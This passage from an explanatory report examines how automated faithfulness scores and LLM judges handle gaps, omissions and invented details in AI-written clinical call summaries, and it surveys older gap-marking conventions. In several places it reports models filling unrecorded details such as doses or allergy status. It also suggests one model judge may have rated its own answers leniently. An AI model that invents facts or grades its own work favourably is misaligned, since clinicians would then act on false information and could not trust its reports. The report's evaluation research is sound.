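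Errors in a real summary aren't independent, because some claims rest on others. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the caller named the right drug. If the drug is right, the inferences about the prescription, the blood pressure and the side effect each have a 90% chance of being right. Assume for simplicity that all three are wrong if the drug is wrong. Each inference then has an 85.5% chance of being right overall. A doctor who treated the four claims as independent would put the chance of all four being wrong at about 1 in 6,600, but it is 1 in 20. Writing "if the drug is lisinopril" before the inferences would show the doctor that they depend on the drug, which three separate confidence scores would not.

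A summarizer also has to decide whether to withhold a claim partway through a text. Nguyen and colleagues measured a model's tendency to answer at the point before its first word, when it could still begin with "I don't know". In a summary, the first words usually report something the caller did say, and the missing detail comes later, perhaps just after "takes lisinopril", where a number is the natural continuation. Their measurements don't cover that point. A note template with a separate "Dose" field makes the task more like the one they tested, because the model starts that field afresh and can naturally begin it with "not recorded".

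## Do faithfulness scores reward a marked gap?

People can't check every summary, so developers often use automated faithfulness scores to compare models. Most of these scores don't reward a statement such as "allergies not discussed", and some count it as an error. Under one widely used formula, a summary of the cough call that marks three gaps scores the same as one that invents three facts, and a summary that doesn't mention the gaps scores higher than both.

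### How the scores work

The simplest scores count shared words. They compare the summary either with the record itself or with a reference, which is a summary that a person wrote. ROUGE and BLEU also count shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares embeddings, so it can match words with similar meanings. Suppose the caller's words were "I've had a cough for three days, no fever. I take lisinopril", and the nurse answered "You should have a chest X-ray". Here are two ways of finishing the summary:

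> Lisinopril dose not recorded. Allergies not recorded. Examination not recorded.

> Lisinopril 10 mg. No known allergies. Chest clear on examination.

Both versions have ten words. The honest version shares one word with the call ("lisinopril") and the invented version shares three ("lisinopril", "no" and "chest"), so measuring word overlap gives the invented version a higher score.

An entailment classifier is a model that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe several scores built on such classifiers. One uses the probability that the source implies the summary. Another averages, over the summary's sentences, the probability that the source doesn't contradict each one. This second score would give "10 mg" a nearly perfect score, because nothing in the call contradicts it. A third, MiniCheck,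 checks whether some source sentence implies each summary sentence. It should reject "10 mg", but it will probably also reject "allergies not discussed", because no single sentence of the call implies that allergies never came up, and confirming it requires reading the whole call.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that question-answering scores such as QAGS and FEQA generate questions from the summary and check whether the source gives consistent answers. If the summary of a call says "no known allergies", the software might ask what allergies the caller has. The summary's answer is "none" and the call has no answer, so the two don't match. If the summary says "allergies not discussed", neither text has an answer. A score could count that as a match, which would reward marking the gap, or discard the question as useless.

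The last family splits a summary into small claims and checks each one. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely known version, usually written RAGAS. A language model first turns each sentence into one or more short statements. It then decides, with a brief explanation, whether the source supports each statement. The score is

$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of statements and $|V|$ is the number that the model found supported. The toolkit's documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, works through an answer about Einstein's birth. The source describes Einstein as German-born and gives 14 March 1879 as the date. The answer "born in Germany on 20th March 1879" splits into two statements, of which the source supports the first, so the score is 1/2.

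The source doesn't state that Einstein was born in Germany. RAGAS accepts the statement because a reader can infer it, and has no separate category for inferences. A lenient model might therefore accept "hypertension" in the cough call and give it the same credit as "no fever".

### The cough call under three counting rules

The silent summary of the cough call scores 5/5 because the recording supports all five of its statements: the cough, the three days, the absence of fever, the lisinopril and the advice to have an X-ray. Adding three statements that the dose, allergies and examination are not recorded lowers the score to 5/8 if the model counts them as unsupported. A summary that instead invented a dose, an allergy status and an examination finding would also score 5/8.

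A model given the RAGAS prompt might count "not recorded" as unsupported, even though it is a true statement about the recording. The model has to judge whether the information *present* in the source supports each statement, and a gap is information that isn't present.

Mohammadi tested this in practice on 20 answers from his pilot that he had labelled by hand. He judged five clean and found at least one unsupported claim in each of the other fifteen. RAGAS, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored all 20 below 1, and no cut-off separated the clean answers from the rest. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Treating any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim matched his labels on 15 of the 20 answers, the same result as flagging every answer. His own judge, whose instructions allow for correct withholding, matched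 his labels on 19.

Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether an answer stays within its source. He concludes that such scores are unsuitable when the source is incomplete by design. That seems right, though 20 answers and one judge model can't show how often RAGAS would penalize a mark in a clinical note.

Another toolkit, DeepEval, instead counts any claim as faithful unless the source contradicts it, according to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). In that study, answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. Answers written without any passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for them to contradict. This rule doesn't penalize gap statements, but it also accepts most invented claims.

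TruLens, another evaluation toolkit, splits a text into sentences, drops trivial ones such as greetings, has a language model grade how well the source supports each of the rest, and averages the grades. By default it counts abstentions as supported. If each item in the cough call has its own sentence and gets either full marks or none, the three rules give these scores:

| What earns credit | Silent | Marked | Invented |
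|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the source supports (RAGAS) | 5/5 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Whatever the source doesn't contradict (DeepEval) | 5/5 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Whatever the source supports, and any abstention (TruLens default) | 5/5 | 8/8 | 5/8 |

Only the TruLens rule gives the marked summary and the invented one different scores, and none of the three rules scores the marked summary higher than the silent one. The TruLens rule would also give full marks to a summary consisting of eight "not recorded" statements, even though the recording contains five of those details.

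### Short summaries score well

Leaving things out raises a faithfulness score whenever the omitted statements might have failed the check. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, ran into this problem when they trained small models to summarize more faithfully and measured the results with a score adapted from RAGAS. Longer summaries tended to score lower, and very short ones could score well while containing too little to be useful. They therefore averaged the faithfulness score $F$ with a completeness score $C$:

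$$B=\frac{C+F}{2}$$

GPT-4o rated completeness from 1 to 5, with the source and a human-written summary for comparison. The researchers then rescaled the rating to a maximum of 1.

The balanced score penalizes a summary that omits most of its source, but it doesn't reward one for marking gaps in the source itself. If the judge compares the three summaries of the cough call with the recording, all three are complete, and the silent one gets 1.00 while the invented and marked ones get 0.81. If the judge instead expects all eight items of a note template, the invented summary is complete and the other two are 5/8 complete. The invented and silent summaries then tie at 0.81, and the marked one comes last at 0.63. Even if the judge counted a marked gap as a completed item, all three would tie at 0.81.

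Better models can improve on both completeness and faithfulness, so the trade-off between them isn't inevitable. Before training, the smallest of Lakara's models averaged 2.57 out of 5 for completeness and 0.72 for faithfulness, while the largest averaged 3.30 and 0.95.

Lakara and colleagues also ran the faithfulness score on summaries that people had already checked for hallucinations. The score did differ between the two groups, averaging 0.97 for the 651 clean summaries and 0.81 for the 185 with hallucinations. But 0.81 is high for summaries that contain invented facts. One invented fact among five statements lowers the score by only a fifth, whether it concerns a hobby or an allergy, and at least one of the 185 received the maximum score.

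The marked summary of the cough call, at 0.63, would score well below the average for summaries with hallucinations. In one of their tests, Lakara and colleagues labelled any summary below 0.9 as hallucinated. If the score counts three marked gaps as unsupported, a summary needs at least 27 supported statements to reach 0.9, which is more than most short calls contain. Lakara and colleagues also used the faithfulness score to choose which version of each model to keep during training. That was reasonable for their material, but a developer who did the same with clinical notes would tend to keep the versions that marked the fewest gaps.

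### How well the scores match people's ratings

Researchers validate a faithfulness score by comparing it with human judgments. To test RAGAS, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages, generated a question about each, and had ChatGPT answer once with the page and once without it. Two people chose the more faithful answer in each pair. RAGAS scores matched their choices 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10. This is a good result, but every question had to be fully answerable from the page, so there were no gaps to point out.

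Later studies have tested the older scores on less familiar material. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, used 120 "hotel highlights", short advertising lines that a model had written from longer hotel descriptions. About 20 people judged each one, and the researchers compared each score with the share of people who saw an error. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, used summaries of everyday chats, and people rated each summarized point from 1 to 5. The table gives correlations with people's judgments:

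| Score | Hotel highlights | Chat summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared single words | 0.63 | — |
| ROUGE (best version reported) | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| LaBSE, another embedding score | 0.12 | — |
| Older entailment classifier | 0.08 | — |
| Newer entailment classifier | 0.67 | — |
| Language model rating the whole summary | — | 0.16 |
| Language model rating each point | — | 0.47 |
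| Language model's yes/no verdict on each point, weighted by its confidence | — | 0.58 |

On hotels, counting shared words beat most of the trained scores, and only the newer entailment classifier did better. This is probably because a highlight restates a line or two of the description, so an invented detail brings in new words. One false highlight listed views across the Hudson River for a Dubai hotel, words that appear nowhere in the hotel's description. LaBSE missed such details because the highlight and the description were still on the same topic.

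Word overlap did much worse on the chats. One difference is that Malin and colleagues compared each summary with a person's short summary rather than the chat itself, so a correct detail that the person had left out or worded differently would look like an error. Checking point by point helped a lot, though perhaps partly because people had also rated the summaries point by point. Combining all the scores into one raised the best correlation only from 0.578 to 0.581.

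Despite the hotel result, word overlap isn't a good choice for notes that mark gaps, because a true statement about a gap also uses words that the record lacks. Negation can easily make its scores misleading too, as Schmidtová and colleagues point out.

A high correlation can also measure something other than faithfulness. CHI scores a summary by comparing its names, relationships and numbers with those in the source and a reference. Katwe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 for CHI when ranking 16 summarizing systems by their average on four qualities: consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. For consistency alone, the quality closest to faithfulness, the correlation was 0.25. For judging single summaries, it was 0.08, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck. A score that only ranks systems could help a company choose between two scribes, but not help a doctor decide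 whether to trust one note.

CHI's component for numbers should penalize an invented dose but not a marked gap, because "10 mg" contains a number that isn't in the call, while "dose not recorded" contains no number. CHI could miss an unsupported "no known allergies", which contains neither a name nor a number. It also has trouble with medical wording. In an example from Katwe and colleagues, CHI scored a summary with fabricated conditions above an accurate one that used synonyms such as "heart attack", by 0.339 to 0.299. Adding a database of medical terms narrowed the difference, but the fabricated summary still scored higher, by 0.357 to 0.353.

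The human ratings used to test faithfulness scores are not fully reliable either, so a correct score can be counted as wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two standard sets of news summaries, and two of the researchers then re-examined cases where the models and the original labels disagreed. When both models contradicted the label, the researchers agreed with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other, though they could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

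### When the judge changes

RAGAS and similar scores depend on the language model that checks the claims. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and then the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers, and compared how often the two tested models handled a part of a question properly, either by answering from the material alone or by withholding. These are the results without the instruction to stay within the material:

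| Judge | Haiku's answers | Llama's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | 10 points (1 to 19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 points (−11 to 8) |

Haiku looked better than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but the difference disappeared with a second, stronger judge. The second judge was stricter with both models, especially Haiku. It found unsupported additions on 56% of the covered parts in Haiku's answers and 41% in Llama's, up from 25% and 26% with the first judge. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but the two models also write differently, and Mohammadi can't tell which explanation is right. Both judges come from Anthropic, so a judge from another company might give a different result.

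Strengthened claims caused much of the disagreement between the judges and Mohammadi. He labelled three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first sample, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts (0.89 when corrected for chance). At that point the rules had no verdict for a correct answer with an unsupported addition. After he introduced one, they agreed on 18 parts in the second sample (0.45), and five of the twelve disagreements were his own mistakes. He then wrote clearer rules, covering cases such as "most" becoming "all". In the third sample, he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts (0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 (0.61).

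When Mohammadi reread the disagreements from the third sample, he found that Haiku had missed three strengthened answers and that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. A person and a model can therefore agree on whether a note answers the question about allergies but disagree on whether it has changed "advised" to "arranged", and a single agreement figure would not show this difference.

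A model that marks more errors isn't necessarily a better judge. When Schmidtová and colleagues had language models mark the errors in hotel highlights, GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right about those. Telling the models to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct highlight made them mark more errors. These models are now old, but a developer would still need to compare a newer model's judgments with people's before relying on it.

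### What a suitable score would need

A score for summaries of incomplete records should give credit for a correct gap statement, because it tells the reader something useful. It should also penalize a false one, or a model could mark everything as missing. If the template has a fixed list of items, one possible score is

$$\text{score}=s+vm-ku-gf$$

where $s$ is the number of supported claims, $m$ the number of correct gap statements, $u$ the number of unsupported claims and $f$ the number of false gap statements. The other letters are weights. As in the previous section, let a correct gap statement be worth half a point ($v=0.5$) and an unsupported claim cost nine ($k=9$). A false gap statement mostly wastes the doctor's time, so let it cost one ($g=1$). The cough call then gives:

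| Summary | Supported | Correct gaps | Unsupported | False gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the three gaps | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Leaves them out silently | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Marks all eight items "not recorded" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −3.5 |
| Fills the three gaps | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −22 |

The order is now right. The marked summary comes first whatever the exact weights, as long as $v$ is positive and neither penalty is negative. But only gaps on the list should earn credit. Otherwise a model could gain half a point for noting that the recording doesn't cover some irrelevant detail.

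A checker should count labelled inferences, such as "probably for high blood pressure (inferred)", separately and check whether each one is reasonable given the recording. The same inference without a label should count as unsupported, however likely it is. RAGAS can't make this distinction because it only checks whether the source supports the statement.

None of the published scores described here does all of this, but several do part of it. A variant of the TruLens score also takes as input the question a text is meant to answer. It gives an abstention a low score if the question can be answered from the source, and counts it as supported if not. A summary has no single question, but a developer could turn each template heading into one, such as "What is the caller allergic to?", and give zero for any heading the summary skips. The marked summary would then score 8/8 and the other two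 5/8. This finally ranks the marked summary first, but it penalizes skipping a heading as much as inventing an answer.

Mohammadi's verdicts also credit correct withholding and penalize needless withholding. But they treat silence and a marked gap alike, so the silent and marked summaries would both get 8/8. They also count hedged guesses as unsupported, so even a sensible, clearly labelled inference would lose credit. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores whole answers more simply, giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On the eight items, the silent and marked summaries would get 5 points each and the invented one 2. Abridge's five-step scale separates inferences from observations, but it grades how well the conversation supports a claim, not whether the note labels it as an inference.

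Anyone who builds the missing score will also need new test material, because none of the validation studies above measured how scores treat correct gap statements. Researchers could delete known details from complete transcripts and write four summaries of each: one that marks the gaps, one that skips them, one that fills them, and one that wrongly marks details as missing when the transcript still contains them. Doctors could then rank the summaries by how safe they would be to act on, and the researchers could check whether a score produces the same ranking and set its weights to match.

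## Can automated judges notice what a summary leaves out?

Faithfulness scores measure whether the record supports the statements in a summary, so they don't detect facts that the summary leaves out. Developers can instead ask a judge model whether anything important is missing. In tests so far, judges were much better at catching invented facts than omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the record and then looked for each one in the summary, but they still missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission.

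Here is a summary of the cough call with an omission:

> Caller reports three days of cough and no fever. Nurse advised a chest X-ray.

The summary omits the lisinopril that the caller mentioned. If it had included an invented dose, a judge could search the transcript for "10 mg" and find nothing. But this summary contains nothing about medicines to look up, so the judge has to go through everything the caller said and notice that one item is missing from the summary. It then has to decide whether the omission matters, because every summary leaves some things out on purpose.

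Comparing the two texts can reveal this omission, but it can't reveal that nobody mentioned allergies, because neither text contains the topic:

| | In the summary | Not in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | Supported (the cough) | Omission (the lisinopril) |
| Not in the record | Inference or gap-filling (a dose of 10 mg) | Unrecorded (allergies) |

An automated judge can find omissions if it starts from the record, but if it starts from the summary, it can check only what the summary includes. To find matters that were never recorded, it needs a list of topics from a source other than the summary or the record.

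### Missing lines in poems and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to *AbstentionBench*) tested a very simple version of the problem. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two texts line by line.

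The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted, and all three scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On deleted lines, they scored 30–74% on poems and 29–36% on code. Fu and colleagues give the average drop as 56.9%, which appears to mean percentage points. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so their style also made them stand out, which may explain part of the difference.

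The researchers suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token it can look back at. Leaving out a scaling constant, token $i$ gets the weight

$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

where $q$ is the query and $k_i$ the key. An inserted line has keys of its own, so the model can give it a high weight. A deleted line has no keys in the edited copy, and the model has to work out that a match is missing.

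To test this idea, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Deleted lines | Deleted lines with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A row of underscores also helped, though less. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing and how many. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for clinical notes, where a single missing fact can matter.

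All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Markers can't help a judge find omissions in a summary, because whoever placed them would already have to know where the omissions were. They might help with gaps in the record itself. For example, transcription software could write "recording stops here" at the end of the cough call, which would give the summarizer some text to attend to.

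### Building notes with known omissions

Omissions are harder to find in a clinical note because it doesn't copy the transcript line by line. Fox and colleagues studied this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which accompanies their audit of three scribes. They needed notes that were definitely missing a particular fact.

Researchers often grade a scribe's note against a clinician's note on the same consultation. But as mentioned earlier, every clinician's note the team checked disagreed with its transcript. In the British set, 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies were missing facts. If the clinician's note leaves out an allergy, a scribe's note that also omits it looks complete, and one that includes it seems to contain a fabrication.

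The team therefore built its answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Further model calls looked for unsupported facts, trivia, and information that couldn't have come from the transcript.
2. A model corrected the reference note against this list to produce a "clean" note.
3. Models found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, then deleted either all of these statements or only the main one.
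4. Models from two different families checked the result, and the team discarded the failures.

People had already written fact lists for 27 consultations, and the first step recovered 646 of the 650 facts on those lists. Removing facts was harder, because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. The check failed 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

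The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The main results use 495 of these pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

### Close to chance on omissions

Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, all using the same GPT-family model. The judges differed in whether they checked accuracy alone or completeness too, whether they gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they answered once or eight times. Each judge rated the two notes in a pair separately. The researchers then calculated how often the flawed note got the lower rating, counting ties as half:

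$$D=P(s_{\text{flawed}}<s_{\text{clean}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{flawed}}=s_{\text{clean}})$$

They call this paired discrimination, and guessing gives 0.5. Across the eight judges, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Here are four of them:

| Judge | Added or altered | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, verdict, once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and completeness, verdict, once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
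| Accuracy only, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

In the pairs with omissions, the last judge scored the flawed note lower 43% of the time, the same 41% of the time, and higher 16% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives $0.43+0.205\approx0.63$.

A hospital checking a note has no clean copy to compare it with. Without one, the same judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two of the verdict judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

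Changing the judges' prompts helped little. The judge that the researchers' company uses in its product is instructed not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the team's 10% limit for usability. The researchers also tried a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its new prompt for the best judge passed a selection test on 20 consultations, but improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on 47 new ones.

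These judges answered without reasoning first. With a reasoning budget, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. The choice of model matters too. With a plain prompt and a single call, a Gemini model caught 19.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. So an open question can sometimes be useful, but Gemini was still much better on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68).

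### Listing the facts and checking each one

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no specific fact to search for. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of turning that question into many specific ones, like "Does the note record that the caller takes lisinopril?"

One approach checks the note in separate steps. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model call removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38 facts. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

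The other is a single prompt, which the rewriting program had produced in an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. It worked poorly until the researchers gave the judge room to reason. They flagged a note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
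| Notes with a critical omission caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The difference in detection is larger than chance would explain. The difference in false alarms is less certain, because it comes from 3 and 7 flags on 112 clean notes.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes contain an omission, close to the share in the scribe audit. The pipeline would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 23 other notes, so about 62% of its flags would be right. The single prompt would catch 55 and wrongly flag 53, so about half of its flags would be right. An unflagged note would still have a 12% chance of containing an omission with the pipeline and 11% with the single prompt, only slightly below the 15% chance before the check.

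The list explains only part of the pipeline's advantage over an ordinary judge. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the same kind of list but asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those answers loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. In a subset of the notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed ones, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

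The pipeline is poor at catching invented facts, because adding one doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A hospital using it would also need a faithfulness judge. The single prompt handled both omissions and added or altered content, with a paired discrimination of 0.98 on the latter.

Both methods behaved differently on 261 notes that the commercial scribes had written. The pipeline caught 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found no errors. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict audit missed. With a lower cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% and flagged 5.2%, so a hospital would need to use its own notes to set the cut-off.

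### Omissions that both methods miss

Both methods usually miss an omission when the note leaves a fact out of its proper place but mentions it elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. For example, a note on the cough call might leave lisinopril off the list of medicines but say under "Assessment" that lisinopril could be causing the cough. A judge that looks for the drug anywhere in the note will find it and miss its absence from the list.

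The judge is right to accept this note if the doctor reads all of it, since the information is there, but not if the doctor checks only the medicines before prescribing. In 55 of the 61 such pairs that the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, but they haven't tested this.

### How independent the evidence is

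Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results, because their company builds evaluation tools and they designed the pipeline. The pipeline also resembles the method they used to build the test, so the test may favour it. They point out that a crude fact-checking recipe with different prompts ordered the pairs about equally well. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time, but that physician is a co-author. No outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are failures of documentation. The team has released the test pairs and prompts, and reports that its company's judge performed close to chance on omissions, which makes the negative findings easier to believe.

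Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether judges can distinguish complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on one set of answers and 0.50 to 0.66 on another, excluding some judges whose scores the test design inflated. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had models review lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. The models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

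### Two other kinds of detector

Another approach is cheaper to run because it doesn't use large language models. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) combine embeddings from a small language model with anomaly detection, which looks for items that don't fit the rest. They describe its performance on French medical texts as satisfactory compared with GPT-based methods, including G-Eval. G-Eval may be a weak comparison, since a version of it scored only 0.57 on omissions in Fox's test. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so this approach will probably detect a missing topic more easily than a missing detail. For example, it could miss the omission of a penicillin allergy from a summary that discusses antibiotics.

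In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) look for gaps in the source, not in the summary. Their method summarizes roughly the last five minutes of a long conversation, a stretch whose meaning often depends on what people said earlier. A small model picks out important messages that are unclear on their own, such as those that mention an unnamed person or a decision without its reasons. For each one, it writes a search query that describes the missing evidence without guessing the answer. The software then searches the earlier conversation and keeps the most relevant messages. On histories of up to 160,000 tokens, this recovered more of the needed evidence than keeping recent messages, keeping a running summary, or using ordinary search.

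If the caller had said "it's the same cough as in March", such a system could look for a call from March. If it found none, the summary could report that the caller mentioned an earlier cough that the record doesn't describe. But this works only because the caller's sentence shows that something is missing, and a call in which nobody mentions allergies contains no such clue.

### Could a checklist reveal unrecorded facts?

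A clinic could list the topics it expects in a call about a cough and have a model search the transcript for each one. No one seems to have tested this directly, but related results suggest how to design it.

Without a list of what to check for, models notice only some of the gaps. *LexPilot* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a person seeking advice on a Chinese civil case had given enough detail. The best score was below 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

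Clinicians, rather than a model, should probably write the checklist. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at writing out the whole set. When models wrote tests for computer programs, they invented requirements that the instructions didn't contain, and their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. These models answered without reasoning first. Letting them reason closed the gap in some other tasks but didn't reliably fix the program tests. A model that writes a new checklist for every call could similarly leave out allergies or demand an irrelevant detail.

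The list should also be short. When Fox and colleagues let less important facts trigger a flag, the pipeline caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but flagged 35.7% of the clean ones. A long checklist of topics would likewise fill a note with mentions of gaps that don't matter. Vera Zúñiga's approach of asking only about inputs that could change the result would help.

A checklist could also lead a model to invent information, because a heading such as "Allergies" works like a question. In Mohammadi's pilot, models filled most of the gaps in such questions until they were instructed not to. A safer design would separate the check from the writing. For each topic, the model would return either a quotation from the transcript or "none", and ordinary code would confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript. An invented allergy status would fail this check. Someone would still have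 to check that each quotation is relevant, since a "no" could have answered a different question.

For the cough call, the result might look like this:

| Topic | Quotation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | "no fever" | Caller reports none |
| Medicines | "I take lisinopril" | Lisinopril; the recording doesn't show whether there are others |
| Dose | None | Not in the recording |
| Allergies | None | Not in the recording |
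| Shortness of breath | None | Not in the recording |

"Not in the recording" is more accurate than "not asked", because the nurse may have asked after the recording stopped.

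## Which ways of marking work?

Editors, intelligence analysts and designers of medical records had ways of marking gaps and inferences long before language models existed. No study seems to have compared the main methods on the same summaries. Separate studies suggest that a model's own labels are unstable, and that a mark is more reliable when code or a person can check the evidence behind it.

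### Conventions older than language models

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions and papyri use a shared set of signs called the Leiden conventions. *Guidelines for editing papyri* (Fournet, Benaissa and colleagues, 2022), which contains the current rules for papyrologists, still cites a 1932 article on unifying editors' methods. Most of the signs below come from *Epigraphic Conventions* in IRT2009, an online edition of inscriptions. The dots come from EpiDoc, guidelines for encoding ancient texts. The last column gives a rough equivalent in a recorded call.

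| Sign | Meaning | Equivalent in a call |
|---|---|---|
| abc | Clearly read | "No fever" |
| ABC | Letters clear, but the editor can't make sense of them | A clearly audible drug name that nobody recognizes |
| Dots under letters | Damaged or ambiguous outside their context | A half-audible word |
| [abc] | Lost, restored by the editor | A word hidden by a click, which the sentence supplies |
| [..c. 4..] | About four characters lost, not restorable | Ten seconds of noise |
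| [..?..] | Unknown number of characters lost | Whatever followed the X-ray advice |

In an edited inscription, a reader can ignore everything in square brackets and see what the stone still shows. The signs also give the size of a gap. This would be useful in a clinical note, because ten minutes of noise could hide more than ten seconds would, such as a diagnosis rather than a dose. However, the signs cover only what a text said or probably said. An editor could restore "I take lis[inop]ril", but would have no sign for "so the caller probably has high blood pressure". Editors have also disagreed about the status of restored text, and have often been careless with the dots.

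Medical records also need to show why a value is missing. *DataAbsentReason* (2019), from the standards organization HL7, lists 15 codes for this, for use with HL7's FHIR format. Four are kinds of "unknown": the source didn't know when asked, the source declined to answer, nobody asked, or the value may become known later. Others cover tests not performed, technical errors, and information withheld for privacy. HL7 warns that using the privacy code may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that withheld information exists.

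These distinctions affect what a doctor does next. If nobody asked about allergies, the doctor can ask, but if the caller was asked and didn't know, the doctor may have to look for old records. In the cough call, "unknown" is the right code for allergies, because "not asked" would go beyond what the recording shows. No code specifically means that the record ends early, although "error" would fit if the equipment failed.

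For inferences, the best model is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis. It requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on the information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would change if it were wrong. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%.

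A summary of the cough call that followed the directive would say, "The caller takes lisinopril. This is likely for high blood pressure, assuming the caller named the right drug." The directive was written for trained analysts whose work others review, so it doesn't address whether a model can sort its own statements this way.

### Yes, no and not documented

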